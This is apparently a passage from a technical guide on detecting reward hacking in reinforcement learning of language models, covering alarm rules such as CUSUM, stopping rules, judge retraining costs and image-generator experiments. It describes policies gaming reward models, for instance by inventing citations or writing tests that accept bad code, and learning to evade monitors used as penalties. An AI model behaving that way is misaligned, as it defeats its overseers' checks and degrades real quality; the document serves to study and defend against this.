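A developer with no earlier runs can set the baseline from the start of the current run, for example from the first five or ten checkpoints. This works only for signals that should stay level while training is healthy. It also assumes that the policy isn't already exploiting the reward model, but in Sahoo and Shenk's legal run it was doing so during the calibration period. Some methods update the baseline with every reading that doesn't trigger an alarm. That gives more data, but if an exploit spreads slowly enough, the baseline will rise along with it.

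The right threshold also depends on the consequences of mistakes. Researchers who study control charts often assume an average of 200 or 370 readings between false alarms, but Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missed ones. A false alarm that leads to an extra round of grading does much less harm than one that ends a healthy run, so an alarm that only triggers grading can have a looser threshold.

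### Two rules on one example

The simplest rule for gold scores counts consecutive declines:

1. Start with a count of zero.
2. At each checkpoint, add 1 to the count if the gold score is lower than at the previous checkpoint. Otherwise, reset the count to zero.
3. Raise the alarm when the count reaches a chosen number, usually two, and keep the checkpoint with the best gold score.

The other rule, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that would not be convincing individually:

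1. Start with S = 0.
2. At each checkpoint, replace S with max(0, S + x − k), where x is the standardized reading and k is an allowance for ordinary variation.
3. Raise the alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

In a healthy run, x averages zero, so subtracting k keeps pulling S back toward zero. If x stays above k, S keeps growing. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, k is generally half the shift that the user wants to detect quickly, so a k of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

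This example applies both rules to an invented run. The gap is the training reward model's score minus the average score from several monitoring reward models, standardized against healthy runs. The allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 2.5.

| Checkpoint | Gold score | Declines in a row | Standardized gap | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | – | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 53 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 55 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
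| 4 | 56 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 55.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 56.1 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 54 | 1 | 1.5 | **3.2 (alarm)** |
| 8 | 52 | **2 (alarm)** | 2.0 | 4.7 |

The cumulative sum raises the alarm at checkpoint 7 and the two-decline rule at checkpoint 8. The small recovery at checkpoint 6 resets the decline count, although the gold score has hardly changed since checkpoint 4. No single gap is larger than 2, so a three-sigma limit on individual readings would not have raised an alarm.

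The cumulative sum also gives a rough estimate of when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies the rule to a language model's token-by-token entropy and uses the last reset to zero as this estimate. In the example, S was last zero at checkpoint 3, so the gap probably began to widen around checkpoint 4, when the gold score leveled off. The average gap from checkpoint 4 to the alarm is 1.3 standard deviations.

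The two-decline rule ignores how large each decline is, so it becomes unreliable once a healthy run levels off. If the true quality is constant and each gold score has independent noise, any three successive readings have a one-in-six chance of falling twice in a row. Over eight checkpoints, the rule would raise a false alarm in about 67% of such runs.

In the example, the gold score falls 4.1 points from its peak. If the scores are win rates on the same 300 prompts with one answer each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so the fall is only 1.4 standard errors. With four answers per prompt, the fall would be about 2.7 standard errors. It is sensible to count a decline only when the score is below its previous best by more than noise can easily explain, though this delays the alarm.

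### False alarms against delay

Raising the limit h reduces the false-alarm rate but delays detection. The table assumes an allowance of 0.5, independent and normally distributed readings, and runs of 20 checkpoints.

| Limit h | Healthy runs with a false alarm | Average checkpoints to detect a one-sigma shift | Alarm in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | About 22% | 5.4 | Checkpoint 7 |
| 4 | About 5% | 8.4 | Checkpoint 8 |
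| 5 | Under 2% | 10.4 | None by checkpoint 8 |

With an evaluation every 25 steps, raising the limit from 2.5 to 4 adds about 75 steps to the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift. The added delay is smaller for a larger shift. In the example, the gap reaches the two limits at most one checkpoint apart.

Every rule trades false alarms against detection delay, but some do so better than others. *Quickest Change Detection* cites a proof by Lorden that, as false alarms become very rare, the cumulative sum has the best possible worst-case delay. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares it with a three-sigma limit on individual readings. To detect a one-sigma shift, the cumulative sum with a limit of 5 takes 10.4 readings on average, and the three-sigma limit takes 43.9. For a three-sigma shift, the three-sigma limit is faster, averaging 2.0 readings to the cumulative sum's 2.6.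 Because some exploits spread slowly and others appear within a few steps, it makes sense to run both, as Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend.

The cumulative sum can start partway to its limit when there is particular reason for suspicion, such as after a restart from an earlier checkpoint. Starting S at half the limit cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4. The average time between false alarms falls much less, from 465 readings to 430, for a version of the rule that monitors shifts in both directions.

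All these figures depend on independent readings, but readings of training signals are often correlated. If a developer smooths a signal over five steps, each value shares four steps with the next. A single odd batch then raises five values in a row, and the cumulative sum counts it five times. Averages that don't overlap avoid this problem. The usual remedy for other correlations is to predict each reading from the previous ones and monitor the prediction errors.

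### Many signals and many checkpoints

Each test adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer monitors eight signals at 20 checkpoints and sets each threshold so that 1% of healthy readings exceed it. If these 160 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or 80%.

Testing at every training step produces even more false alarms. Bzik, writing for the standards organization ASTM, describes a machine that takes a measurement every four minutes. With the usual three-sigma limits, about one in 370 readings from a normally running machine falls outside them, so 360 measurements a day produce nearly one false alarm. At that rate, eight training signals checked at each of 500 steps would produce about 11 false alarms per run.

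The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate for the whole run by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of a false alarm in 160 tests, the rate per test is only 0.03%, which requires a threshold of about 3.4 standard deviations. This limits the overall rate even if the signals are correlated, but in that case the thresholds are stricter than necessary.

Correlated measurements can also set off several alarms at once. Response length, headings and bullets tend to rise together, so three style alarms at the same step are closer to one warning than to three. Bzik notes that simultaneous signals from correlated measurements probably share one cause, which can be an error in the measurement itself.

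An alarm that requires signals to agree gives fewer false alarms than one that any single signal can trigger. To date the onset of exploitation, Wang and colleagues required two smoothed signals to both pass their thresholds. If two signals were independent and each gave a false alarm at 1% of checkpoints, both would do so at the same checkpoint only 0.01% of the time. But the alarm can't sound until the slower signal passes its threshold, and it may never sound if an exploit affects only one signal.

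With enough healthy runs, a developer can set one limit that accounts for all of this:

1. Use some healthy runs to estimate each signal's mean and standard deviation at every checkpoint.
2. Run the cumulative sum for every signal on each of the remaining healthy runs, and record the highest value of S in each run, across all signals and checkpoints.
3. Use the largest of these recorded values as the limit for the next run.

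If the next run is healthy and otherwise similar to the n runs in step 2, its chance of exceeding the limit is 1/(n + 1), regardless of how many signals there are or how strongly they are correlated. A 5% false-alarm rate requires 19 runs, while four runs give 20%. Developers who train large policies will rarely have 19 healthy runs of the same recipe, so they will often have to accept more false alarms or rely on assumptions about the noise.

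### The two-decline rule in a simulator

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-decline rule as a way to save computing time on a cloud platform that trains models for many customers. Each simulation had 200 training jobs, 80% of which used reinforcement learning against a learned reward. The platform evaluated each reinforcement learning run after every 15% of its training and stopped it after two consecutive declines in the evaluation score, which serves as a gold score here.

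The researchers compared EvalStop with a rule that stops when the training loss levels off and one that stops every reinforcement learning run 65% of the way through training. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were exploiting the reward, and recall is the share of exploiting runs that the rule stopped.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two declines in evaluation score (EvalStop) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
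| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every run at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The loss rule does poorly because the simulated loss levels off at about the same point in healthy and exploiting runs. Stopping every run at 65% saved the most computing time of the three rules, so savings alone are a bad way to choose one.

The false-alarm rates seem to be calculated over more runs than the paper describes. The paper reports a rate of 64.5% for a rule that stops every reinforcement learning run, but that rule should have a rate of 100% on healthy reinforcement learning runs. The lower figure would make sense if the healthy runs also included the platform's other training jobs, which the rule never stops. If so, EvalStop stopped about 2.3% of healthy reinforcement learning runs, which is still low.

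The more serious limitation is that the simulator generates the pattern the rule is designed to detect. In 60% of the reinforcement learning runs, the evaluation score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declines. In the other 40%, it rises until the end, apart from random noise. The results show that two declines can distinguish these curves, but not how often real runs follow them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the main test still missing is running the rule on real training records.

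In real runs, the two-decline rule could raise false alarms or miss exploitation. A healthy run might level off, and with six or seven evaluations and independent noise, more than half of such runs would trigger the rule. If a policy fooled the gold evaluator, as in Liu and colleagues' study, the gold score would keep rising and the rule would never trigger. The decline might also be too gradual for the rule to detect reliably. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge medical run, the HealthBench score fell by about two standard errors over five evaluations, so chance would have largely determined whether two consecutive readings fell.

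The simulator is more useful for showing how the settings interact:

- **Number of declines.** A single decline stopped 127 runs, although only about 91 were exploiting the reward, so at least 35 or so of the stops were mistakes. Requiring two declines stopped 93 runs, three stopped 57 and four stopped only 2. With evaluations so far apart, few runs had time for four declines after their peak.
- **Evaluation frequency.** Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% at the default interval of 15% and under 1% at an interval of 30%. The paper doesn't report precision for each interval. More frequent evaluations probably raise the false-alarm rate, because the true change between readings gets smaller while the noise stays the same.
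- **Noise.** When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the rule made no mistakes. At 0.05, precision was 91.3% and recall 88.9%. At 0.12, they were 81.1% and 69.6%. For comparison, the scores of exploiting runs fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after their peak.
- **How common exploitation is.** When only 20% of the reinforcement learning runs were exploiting the reward, precision fell to 89.1%. The false-alarm rate was not much higher, but there were fewer real cases among the alarms.

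There is less evidence from real training. Using the outlier signal to decide when to stop training helped Miao and colleagues, but that result doesn't show how often the signal would raise a false alarm in healthy runs.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires only the proxy reward and a bound on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, so it needs no gold scores during training.

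A policy can be represented by a vector η that lists how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later actions. A reward function is a vector of the same length, and a policy's expected reward is the dot product of the two. The difference between the proxy reward R₁ and the true reward is measured by the angle between their vectors, ignoring any part of either vector that contributes the same expected reward under every policy. The developer has to supply an upper bound θ on this angle.

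Let J(π) be the expected proxy reward of policy π. The rule is to stop before the first update for which

[J(π_new) − J(π_old)] / ‖η_new − η_old‖ < sin(θ) · ‖R₁‖

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in the policy. Early in training, the policy can move directly toward higher proxy reward, and the gain per unit is at its maximum, ‖R₁‖. Later it reaches limits, since it can't take an action less than 0% of the time. It then has to move at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, which reduces the gain per unit to cos(φ) · ‖R₁‖.

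The stopping condition holds when φ is greater than 90° − θ, because a true reward within the allowed angle θ of the proxy could then be more than 90° from the update, and the update could lower it. If θ is 30°, training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit falls below half its maximum. For example, an update at 70° to the proxy still gains 34% of the maximum proxy reward per unit, but if the true reward lies 30° to the other side of the proxy, the update is 100° from it and lowers it. With an update at 50°, the angle would be 80° and the true reward would still rise.

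If θ really is an upper bound and the proxy gain per unit steadily decreases, the rule stops before the true reward can fall. It also chooses the point on the training path with the best worst-case true reward. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the theorem.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small decision problems such as moving around a grid. Without it, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type of problem. This happens because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one is still rising.

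The guarantee also depends entirely on θ. The policy can end up as bad as it would without the stopping rule if the bound is too small, and training stops earlier than necessary if it is too large. A developer can estimate the angle from expert judgments, so the method reduces the need for gold scores but doesn't eliminate it.

For a language model, every partial response is a separate state, so η is far too large to compute exactly, and estimating it takes many samples. Replacing it with a simpler distance doesn't solve the problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence while the gold score fell. The proxy gain per unit of that distance stayed nearly constant, so a version of the rule based on it could easily have missed the point where the gold score began to fall.

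### Onset changes with the recipe

The 325 coding runs in *SimHack* suggest that checking more often around a particular training step would be an unreliable way to catch the start of exploitation, because that start varies between runs. *SimHack* trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters under 33 recipes and recorded, at every step, the share of responses that exploited a loophole.

The reward came from programming tests, not a learned judge. A response earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check that the policy could exploit. A program can easily detect the exploit, which in most runs was to write a test function that accepted bad code and in the others was to hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt.

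Several changes to the recipe moved the onset (the step when half of the responses exploited the loophole):

- Sampling more responses per prompt could bring it forward, probably because the policy was more likely to find a rare exploit.
- Training on easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Correct solutions may have become too rare later in training to compete with the exploit.
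- Four prompt orders that the researchers chose with a simulator delayed onset by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders, without lowering the share of honest, correct solutions before onset.

Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. For eight recipes, the researchers trained the larger model ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The average error was 24%, and for one prompt order it was 45%. The simulator reduced the average error to 11% after learning from ten runs of the smaller model.

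An alarm therefore has to work whether exploitation starts early or late in training, and a developer should test it on several repeated runs before relying on it. Changing the learning rate, the prompt order or the number of responses per prompt may make an old baseline unsuitable. If so, the developer needs a new baseline from healthy runs, or wider alarm limits until there are enough runs to build one.

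### Using cheap signals to decide when to buy gold scores

A gold evaluation is too expensive to run at every step, while cheap signals produce too many false alarms to justify stopping a run. A two-stage design uses the cheap signals to decide when to buy extra gold scores:

1. At every step, count style features and record the reward spread. At every checkpoint, save the policy's answers to the held-out prompts and compute the gap between reward models.
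2. Run a cumulative sum on each signal, with a limit low enough that some healthy runs will exceed it.
3. When a signal exceeds its limit, use the last reset to estimate when the change began. Have the gold evaluator grade several answers per prompt from the current checkpoint and from one just before the change.
4. If the judge's score rose between the two checkpoints while the gold score fell, raise the alarm. If the gold score also rose, continue training. If the result is unclear, grade the next checkpoint too.
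5. Run gold evaluations on a sparse schedule even if nothing triggers them.

In the earlier example, the gap would trigger gold grading at checkpoint 7, and the last reset would make checkpoint 3 the comparison. The gold scores at those two checkpoints are 55 and 54, a difference well within the noise, so the result would be unclear. At checkpoint 8, the gold score is 3 points lower than at checkpoint 3. With four answers per prompt, that is about two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a decline if the judge's score has risen.

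Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints and a three-model panel grades 300 answers per checkpoint, which takes 900 calls. Grading every checkpoint takes 18,000 calls, and grading every fifth takes 3,600. Each trigger adds 7,200 calls if the panel grades four answers per prompt at two checkpoints. A run with no triggers therefore uses 20% as many calls as grading every checkpoint, and a run with one trigger uses 60% as many. Two triggers bring the total to 18,000, the same as grading every checkpoint, but the extra grading can detect a change of about 4 points instead of 8.

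The second stage, the gold comparison, removes most false alarms. If the first-stage signals trigger in 40% of healthy runs and the gold comparison wrongly confirms 5% of those, only 2% of healthy runs end with an alarm. But each stage also misses some real cases. If the first-stage signals catch 90% of exploiting runs and the gold comparison confirms 80% of those, the two stages together catch 72%. The first-stage limits should therefore be loose, and one unclear gold result shouldn't end the investigation.

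Scheduled evaluations are necessary because some exploits, such as false claims worded differently each time, may not affect the signals that take little compute. The interval between evaluations determines how long such an exploit can go unnoticed. If the exploit also fools the gold evaluator, the scheduled scores won't reveal it, so someone should read a sample of answers whenever a trigger leads to new grading.

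Karwowski and colleagues describe a theoretical version of this design. Training continues on the proxy until the angle condition shows that the next update might lower the true reward. The method queries an expensive source of information about the true reward only at that point, and the source returns a better proxy and a smaller angle bound. They prove that this eventually reaches the best policy if the bound shrinks to zero with repeated queries. The bound can't shrink to zero if the source is a panel that shares some of the judge's errors.

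The developer should decide before training how to respond to each result, including who reads the answers and who can stop the run. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend such a plan for any control chart, along with regular checks that its limits still suit the process. If triggers become more frequent but the gold comparisons still show no problem, the baseline is probably out of date.

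## Deciding whether to retrain the judge

An alarm means that the reward has probably diverged from quality, but it doesn't identify the cause, and retraining the judge fixes only some of the possible causes. Retraining also costs money, interrupts the run and can produce a worse judge. Before retraining, the developer needs to identify a likely cause and estimate how likely the alarm is to be right and how much harm waiting would do.

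### Six responses to an alarm

- **Continue training.** This makes sense if the policy is still improving, as it was early in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge medical run despite a high exploitation rate.
- **Buy more gold scores.** More grading helps when the evidence is weak, or when it is strong but fits several causes.
- **Return to an earlier checkpoint.** This undoes the damage cheaply if the checkpoint is saved. It leaves the incentive in place, so a policy that resumes with the same judge will probably find the same exploit again.
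- **Stop and keep the best checkpoint.** Stopping is sensible when the remaining improvement is worth less than a repair. Miao and colleagues propose their outlier measure for this purpose, and also for choosing settings such as the strength of the KL penalty.
- **Change the rubric.** The judge may be applying a bad rubric correctly.
- **Retrain the judge.** This is the most expensive response, and it works best when the policy has moved away from the responses the judge learned from.

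A developer will often combine several of these, for example by pausing the run, grading more answers, returning to the last good checkpoint, repairing the judge and then resuming. The responses from the abandoned checkpoints are worth keeping, because they contain the exploits that a new judge has to reject.

### From signals to causes

| What the signals show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
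| The gold score dips at one checkpoint by less than two standard errors | Noisy evaluation | Grade more answers and keep training |
| The judge agrees with the gold evaluator much less on current responses than on those from step 0, and its errors involve answers the starting policy hardly ever wrote | Stale judge | Retrain the judge on current responses |
| The judge makes the same kinds of error as at step 0, but the policy now triggers them more often | Fixed blind spot | Use a stronger judge, or collect examples of that error |
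| The judge and the gold evaluator agree on each criterion, but comparisons without the rubric favor an earlier checkpoint | Incomplete rubric | Add or reweight criteria |
| The judge gives stored responses different scores than before | Changed or faulty scoring code | Fix the code and rescore |
| Every score rises, but people who read whole answers find them worse | The gold evaluator shares the judge's errors | Replace the gold evaluator first |
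| The judge's score and the gold score level off together | The policy has stopped improving | Stop |

Staleness and a blind spot are the hardest causes to tell apart, but the stored responses from step 0 can help. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 60 of 300 current answers, 40 of them for invented citations. The developer searches 3,000 answers from step 0 and finds 30 with invented citations, of which the judge credited 24. The judge already missed most invented citations before training began, and the policy has learned to write more of them. Adding ordinary comparisons may not help much, but using a judge that can look up citations would. If the search had found none, the judge would have been scoring something unfamiliar, and fresh comparisons would be more promising.

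A small trial can also show whether retraining is likely to help. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) recommends fitting a lightweight "shadow" model to recent data and comparing it with the model in use. If the shadow model does much better, the data have changed and retraining should help. If both do badly, the fault may be in the labels, the inputs or the software. Katz writes about forecasting models, but the test is fairly easy to adapt to reward models. A developer could retrain only the last layer of the reward model on a few hundred gold-labeled comparisons from the current policy, then check both versions on comparisons that neither has seen. If both still score the citations too highly, the reward model probably lacks the information it needs to detect them.

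The alarm may include useful evidence. For example, the log-reading agent that Wang and colleagues built identifies the type of exploit and provides supporting responses. A cumulative sum gives only a rough date for the change, so the developer has to gather any other evidence.

### When a refresh is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the policy is exploiting the judge, C the cost of a refresh, and L the loss from waiting until the next chance to decide. A refresh costs C whether or not the alarm was right. Waiting costs L if the policy is exploiting the judge and nothing if it isn't, so it costs pL on average. Refreshing is cheaper when C < pL, which gives the rule

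Retrain when p > C / L

Katz states the same rule for forecasting models and contrasts it with control charts. The rule takes the consequences into account, whereas a control chart triggers when a reading would be surprising in a stable process, however little the change matters.

Suppose a refresh costs $10,000: $6,000 for expert comparisons, $1,000 for computing and $3,000 for staff time to test the new judge. If the policy is exploiting the judge, waiting another 100 steps would lose $40,000, mostly in wasted computing. The refresh is therefore the better choice when the probability of exploitation is above 10,000/40,000 = 25%. For example, waiting costs $8,000 on average at a probability of 20%, which is less than the refresh, but $12,000 at 30%, which is more.

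Computing can be a small part of the total cost of retraining. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (C. Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected published training times that ranged from a few GPU-hours to several thousand. For one reward model that scores each step of a solution, preparing the data took about 2,457 GPU-hours, compared with 120 for training. The paper's list of recurring costs also includes monitoring, new annotation, calibration and validation.

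The loss L depends on how easily the developer can undo the damage. If the developer has saved checkpoints and a reliable gold evaluator, waiting wastes the compute and time used since the last good checkpoint. If nobody can tell which checkpoint was good, the developer may release a damaged policy, and L could be many times larger.

The rule assumes that a refresh prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction s, the refresh saves psL and the threshold becomes

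p > C / (sL)

With s = 0.6, the threshold in the example rises from 25% to 42%. The fraction s is likely to be less than 1. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining a reward model on undesirable behaviors already found in a policy's responses did not prevent exploitation. The value of s should also reflect the diagnosis. If a stale judge and an incomplete rubric are equally likely causes, retraining the judge has at best about an even chance of helping.

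All these costs are guesses, so it's worth checking whether different ones would change the decision. Katz suggests doubling and halving each cost. In the example, changing either cost this way moves the threshold from 25% to 12.5% or 50%. A probability of 67% is above all three thresholds, so the developer should refresh. A probability of 20% is above 12.5% but below 25%, so the decision depends on costs the developer doesn't know precisely, and it's worth spending an afternoon estimating them better.

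### How much an alarm should change the decision

The probability p depends on the detector's error rates and on how common exploitation was to begin with. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the policy is exploiting the judge at this checkpoint, and the detector catches 90% of such cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability of exploitation after an alarm is

p = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × false-alarm rate)

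With a false-alarm rate of 5%, p = 0.09/0.135 = 67%, well above the 25% threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 40%, p = 0.09/0.45 = 20%, which is below the threshold, so the developer should not refresh the judge on the alarm alone. The two detectors catch exploitation equally often and differ only in their false-alarm rates. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, p equals the threshold.

A weak alarm can still justify buying gold scores. Suppose a gold comparison confirms 80% of real cases of exploitation and wrongly confirms 5% of cases without it, and its errors are independent of the detector's. If the probability of exploitation after the alarm is 20%, a confirmation raises it to 80% and a negative result lowers it to 5%. Waiting without the comparison would cost $8,000 on average. Running the comparison and refreshing the judge only after a confirmation would cost $3,600 on average, before the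 price of the comparison, from a 20% chance of a $10,000 refresh and a 4% chance of missing real exploitation and losing $40,000. The comparison is therefore worth up to $4,400. Its 7,200 panel calls would cost $360 at five cents each.

After the 67% alarm, the same comparison wouldn't change the decision to act, because even a negative result would leave the probability at about 30%, still above the threshold. Some grading would still be useful to show which repair is needed.

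The 10% starting probability should come from earlier runs with a similar recipe. It shouldn't depend on the step where exploitation started last time, because onset varied so much between the repeated runs in *SimHack*. Katz suggests raising this probability around known disruptions, which in training could include a new set of prompts or a higher learning rate.

### Fixed schedules and triggered refreshes

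A developer can retrain the judge at regular intervals instead of waiting for an alarm. The best argument for this is that the covariate shift Ackermann and colleagues describe is likely to make the judge less accurate as the policy changes, whether or not a detector flags it. A schedule also limits how long an undetected exploit can last, and it lets the developer book human annotators in advance.

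The most favorable evidence for routine updating comes from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025). Its method, DIAL, continually adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO training. Compared with a reward model trained once on the original preferences, this sped up training and gave a higher true reward, including on a separate evaluation set. When an update takes few resources, C/L is close to zero and there is hardly any reason to wait for an alarm. The question is then how much to change the reward model at each update, which Katz regards as a different problem.

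Triggered updates look better when each update is expensive. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared policies for updating a credit-risk model, using 1.35 million loans and nine yearly evaluations. At each evaluation, their rule could do nothing, recalibrate the predicted probabilities, retrain the model, or do both. Recalibration cost 1 unit and retraining cost 5. After a moderate change in the data, the rule recalibrated only if the probabilities had become inaccurate. It retrained only after severe changes. The version they selected cut retraining-related costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, and ranked borrowers only modestly worse.

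That comparison favors the triggers somewhat, because the researchers derived the candidate thresholds from the same nine years they tested them on, whereas a developer has to choose a threshold before the run. Borrowers also don't adjust their applications at every step to exploit the model's latest errors, as a policy does. Recalibration doesn't repair exploitation, because it changes the size of the scores but not their order. If a padded answer outscores a careful one before recalibration, it still will afterward.

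To see what the choice depends on, suppose a refresh costs $10,000 and exploitation costs $400 per step in a 1,000-step run. Exploitation starts at a random step and lasts until the next refresh.

- A schedule with refreshes at steps 250, 500 and 750 costs $30,000. Exploitation lasts 125 steps on average, which costs another $50,000, for a total of $80,000.
- An alarm that sounds 75 steps after onset leads to a total cost of about $40,000, including one refresh. If the alarm misses the exploit, the loss averages $200,000.

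An alarm that catches 90% of cases therefore costs about $56,000 per exploiting run, less than the schedule. If it catches fewer than 75%, the schedule is cheaper. In healthy runs, the schedule costs $30,000, while an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate costs only $1,000 on average. The sensible compromise is to refresh the judge after a confirmed alarm and set a maximum interval between refreshes, which limits the loss when the alarm fails.

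*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) suggests some rules of thumb: refreshing the reward model every 2,000 steps, acting when KL divergence exceeds 15, stopping if the win rate stalls for more than 200 steps, and doubling the KL weight when rolling back. Developers should treat these numbers as untested. In Wang and colleagues' runs with planted biases, exploitation began long before step 2,000, and a habit such as ending with a line of self-praise can spread to every response while KL divergence stays well below 15. The right values depend on the training recipe and the costs.

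### A working trigger in image generation

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* describes one of the few triggers that researchers have built into a training run and compared with a fixed schedule. The policy is a model that can generate and interpret images. It acts as its own judge, and its reward is how strongly it answers "yes" when asked whether an image matches the prompt. A panel of three image-scoring models provided the independent check.

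The researchers first trained the policy against a frozen copy of its own judge. In all five runs, the reward rose while the panel's score fell. The score on GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, dropped by 7.6 points out of 100. The images remained varied and looked typical of the starting model, so an outlier test could easily have missed the problem. They were coherent but didn't match the prompt, such as one that showed a van instead of a truck.

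When the judge shared its changing weights with the policy, GenEval fell by 9.4 points. To check whether the judge had deteriorated, the researchers used 300 prompts they had prepared before training, each with a good and a bad image. The frozen judge's AUC on these pairs stayed at 0.812, while the shared judge's fell to 0.630. A fixed test like this is a quick way to check whether a judge has changed, but it can't detect staleness, because a frozen judge gets the same score throughout training.

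The frozen judge's staleness was visible only on images from the current policy. On those images, its rank correlation with the outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved away from its starting point.

The researchers then tried scheduled refreshes. They trained for five rounds of 2,000 steps, the interval Roitman recommends. Between rounds, they retrained the judge on current images, using labels from the judge itself, and froze it again. Its agreement with the panel recovered to a peak of 0.50 after the first refresh but only 0.19 after the fourth, and it declined again within every round. This makes sense because a judge that overrates an image will also label it as good, and retraining on that label reinforces the mistake. The experiment is strong evidence against self-labeled refreshes, but it provides little evidence about refreshes with independent labels.

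A stronger KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. The researchers tested seven strengths with the shared judge. At the strengths that let the policy learn, the panel's score still fell, and stronger penalties suppressed learning. So doubling the KL weight after a rollback may only slow the policy down.

Their own solution was to send a few images to the outside panel and use its scores in the reward. The judge follows the policy for the first 250 steps, and then the researchers lock a copy of it to supply the reward. The original judge keeps changing with the policy. The trigger works like this:

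1. The policy generates 12 images for a prompt. For each image, compute h, the changing judge's score minus the locked judge's score.
2. Average h² over the 12 images to get d, and update a running average, m = 0.98 × (previous m) + 0.02 × d.
3. Compare m with its values over the last 200 steps. If it is in the top quarter, have the panel score the three images with the largest h.
4. Replace the rewards of those three images with the panel's scores, converted to the same scale. Use the differences to fit a line that predicts the judge's error from h, and correct the other images' rewards with it.

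The panel scores 3 of 12 images on about a quarter of the steps, or about 1 image in 16 overall. Changing the "top quarter" in step 3 changes how many images the panel scores. This table compares the trigger with a fixed schedule in which the panel scores the same share of images.

| Share of images the panel scores | GenEval, fixed schedule | GenEval, triggered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 64 | 50.1 | 53.5 |
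| 1 in 32 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| 1 in 16 | 58.5 | 60.2 |
| 1 in 4 | 58.2 | 58.4 |

The trigger helps most when outside scores are scarce. When 1 image in 4 gets an outside score, the trigger fires on nearly every step, so its timing matters little. The policy scored 49.5 before training and 44.9 after training on its own locked reward alone. Adding outside scores for 1 image in 16 on a fixed schedule raised the result to 54.4. Having the judge also score noisier versions of each image raised it to 58.5, and the trigger added another 1.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from having outside scores. The results followed the same order on a second image generator.

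This trigger helps a developer allocate a fixed budget, but it can't show whether anything is wrong. It compares m with its own recent values, so it fires on about a quarter of steps even in a healthy run. It also needs a judge that changes with the policy. A language model trained against a separate, frozen reward model has no such second judge, so a developer would have to substitute another signal, such as disagreement among reward models. Nobody has yet shown that the gains would carry over from images to text.

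### Turning a detector into a penalty

If a developer subtracts a working detector's output from the reward, the policy trains against the detector. It can then earn more reward either by giving up the exploit or by continuing it in a form that the detector misses.

The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a calculation to compare selecting models with a test to training them against it. Suppose 10% of training methods produce a good model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. The test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones, but a small change can make a bad model pass. If the developers train models with different methods and keep the first that passes, the chance that it is good is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 50%. If they instead penalize failing the test during training, nearly every model will pass, and the chance that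 a passing model is good probably stays close to 10%.

The 50% figure assumes that the methods are independent draws, but a commenter objected that most of them might work or almost none might. Successive checkpoints from one run are even less independent. A developer who repeatedly returns to a checkpoint and resumes training until the detector raises no alarm is also selecting for policies that the detector misses, though much less strongly than a penalty does.

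Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found experimentally that policies can learn to evade even accurate monitors when those monitors affect the reward. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked as a penalty. Whether its mistakes had a pattern the policy could learn mattered more. Better-designed interventions did reduce exploitation, so penalties can help, but a detector's test results can't justify using it as a penalty.

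The image experiment contains a possible example. When the outside panel scored every image and supplied the whole reward, its average score rose by 1.39 and GenEval reached 51.5. When it scored 1 in 16 images under the trigger, its average score rose by only 0.34, but GenEval reached 60.2. The panel was a useful check while its scores were kept out of the reward, but as the sole reward it gave much higher scores to worse images. Part of the gap comes from other differences between the two methods.

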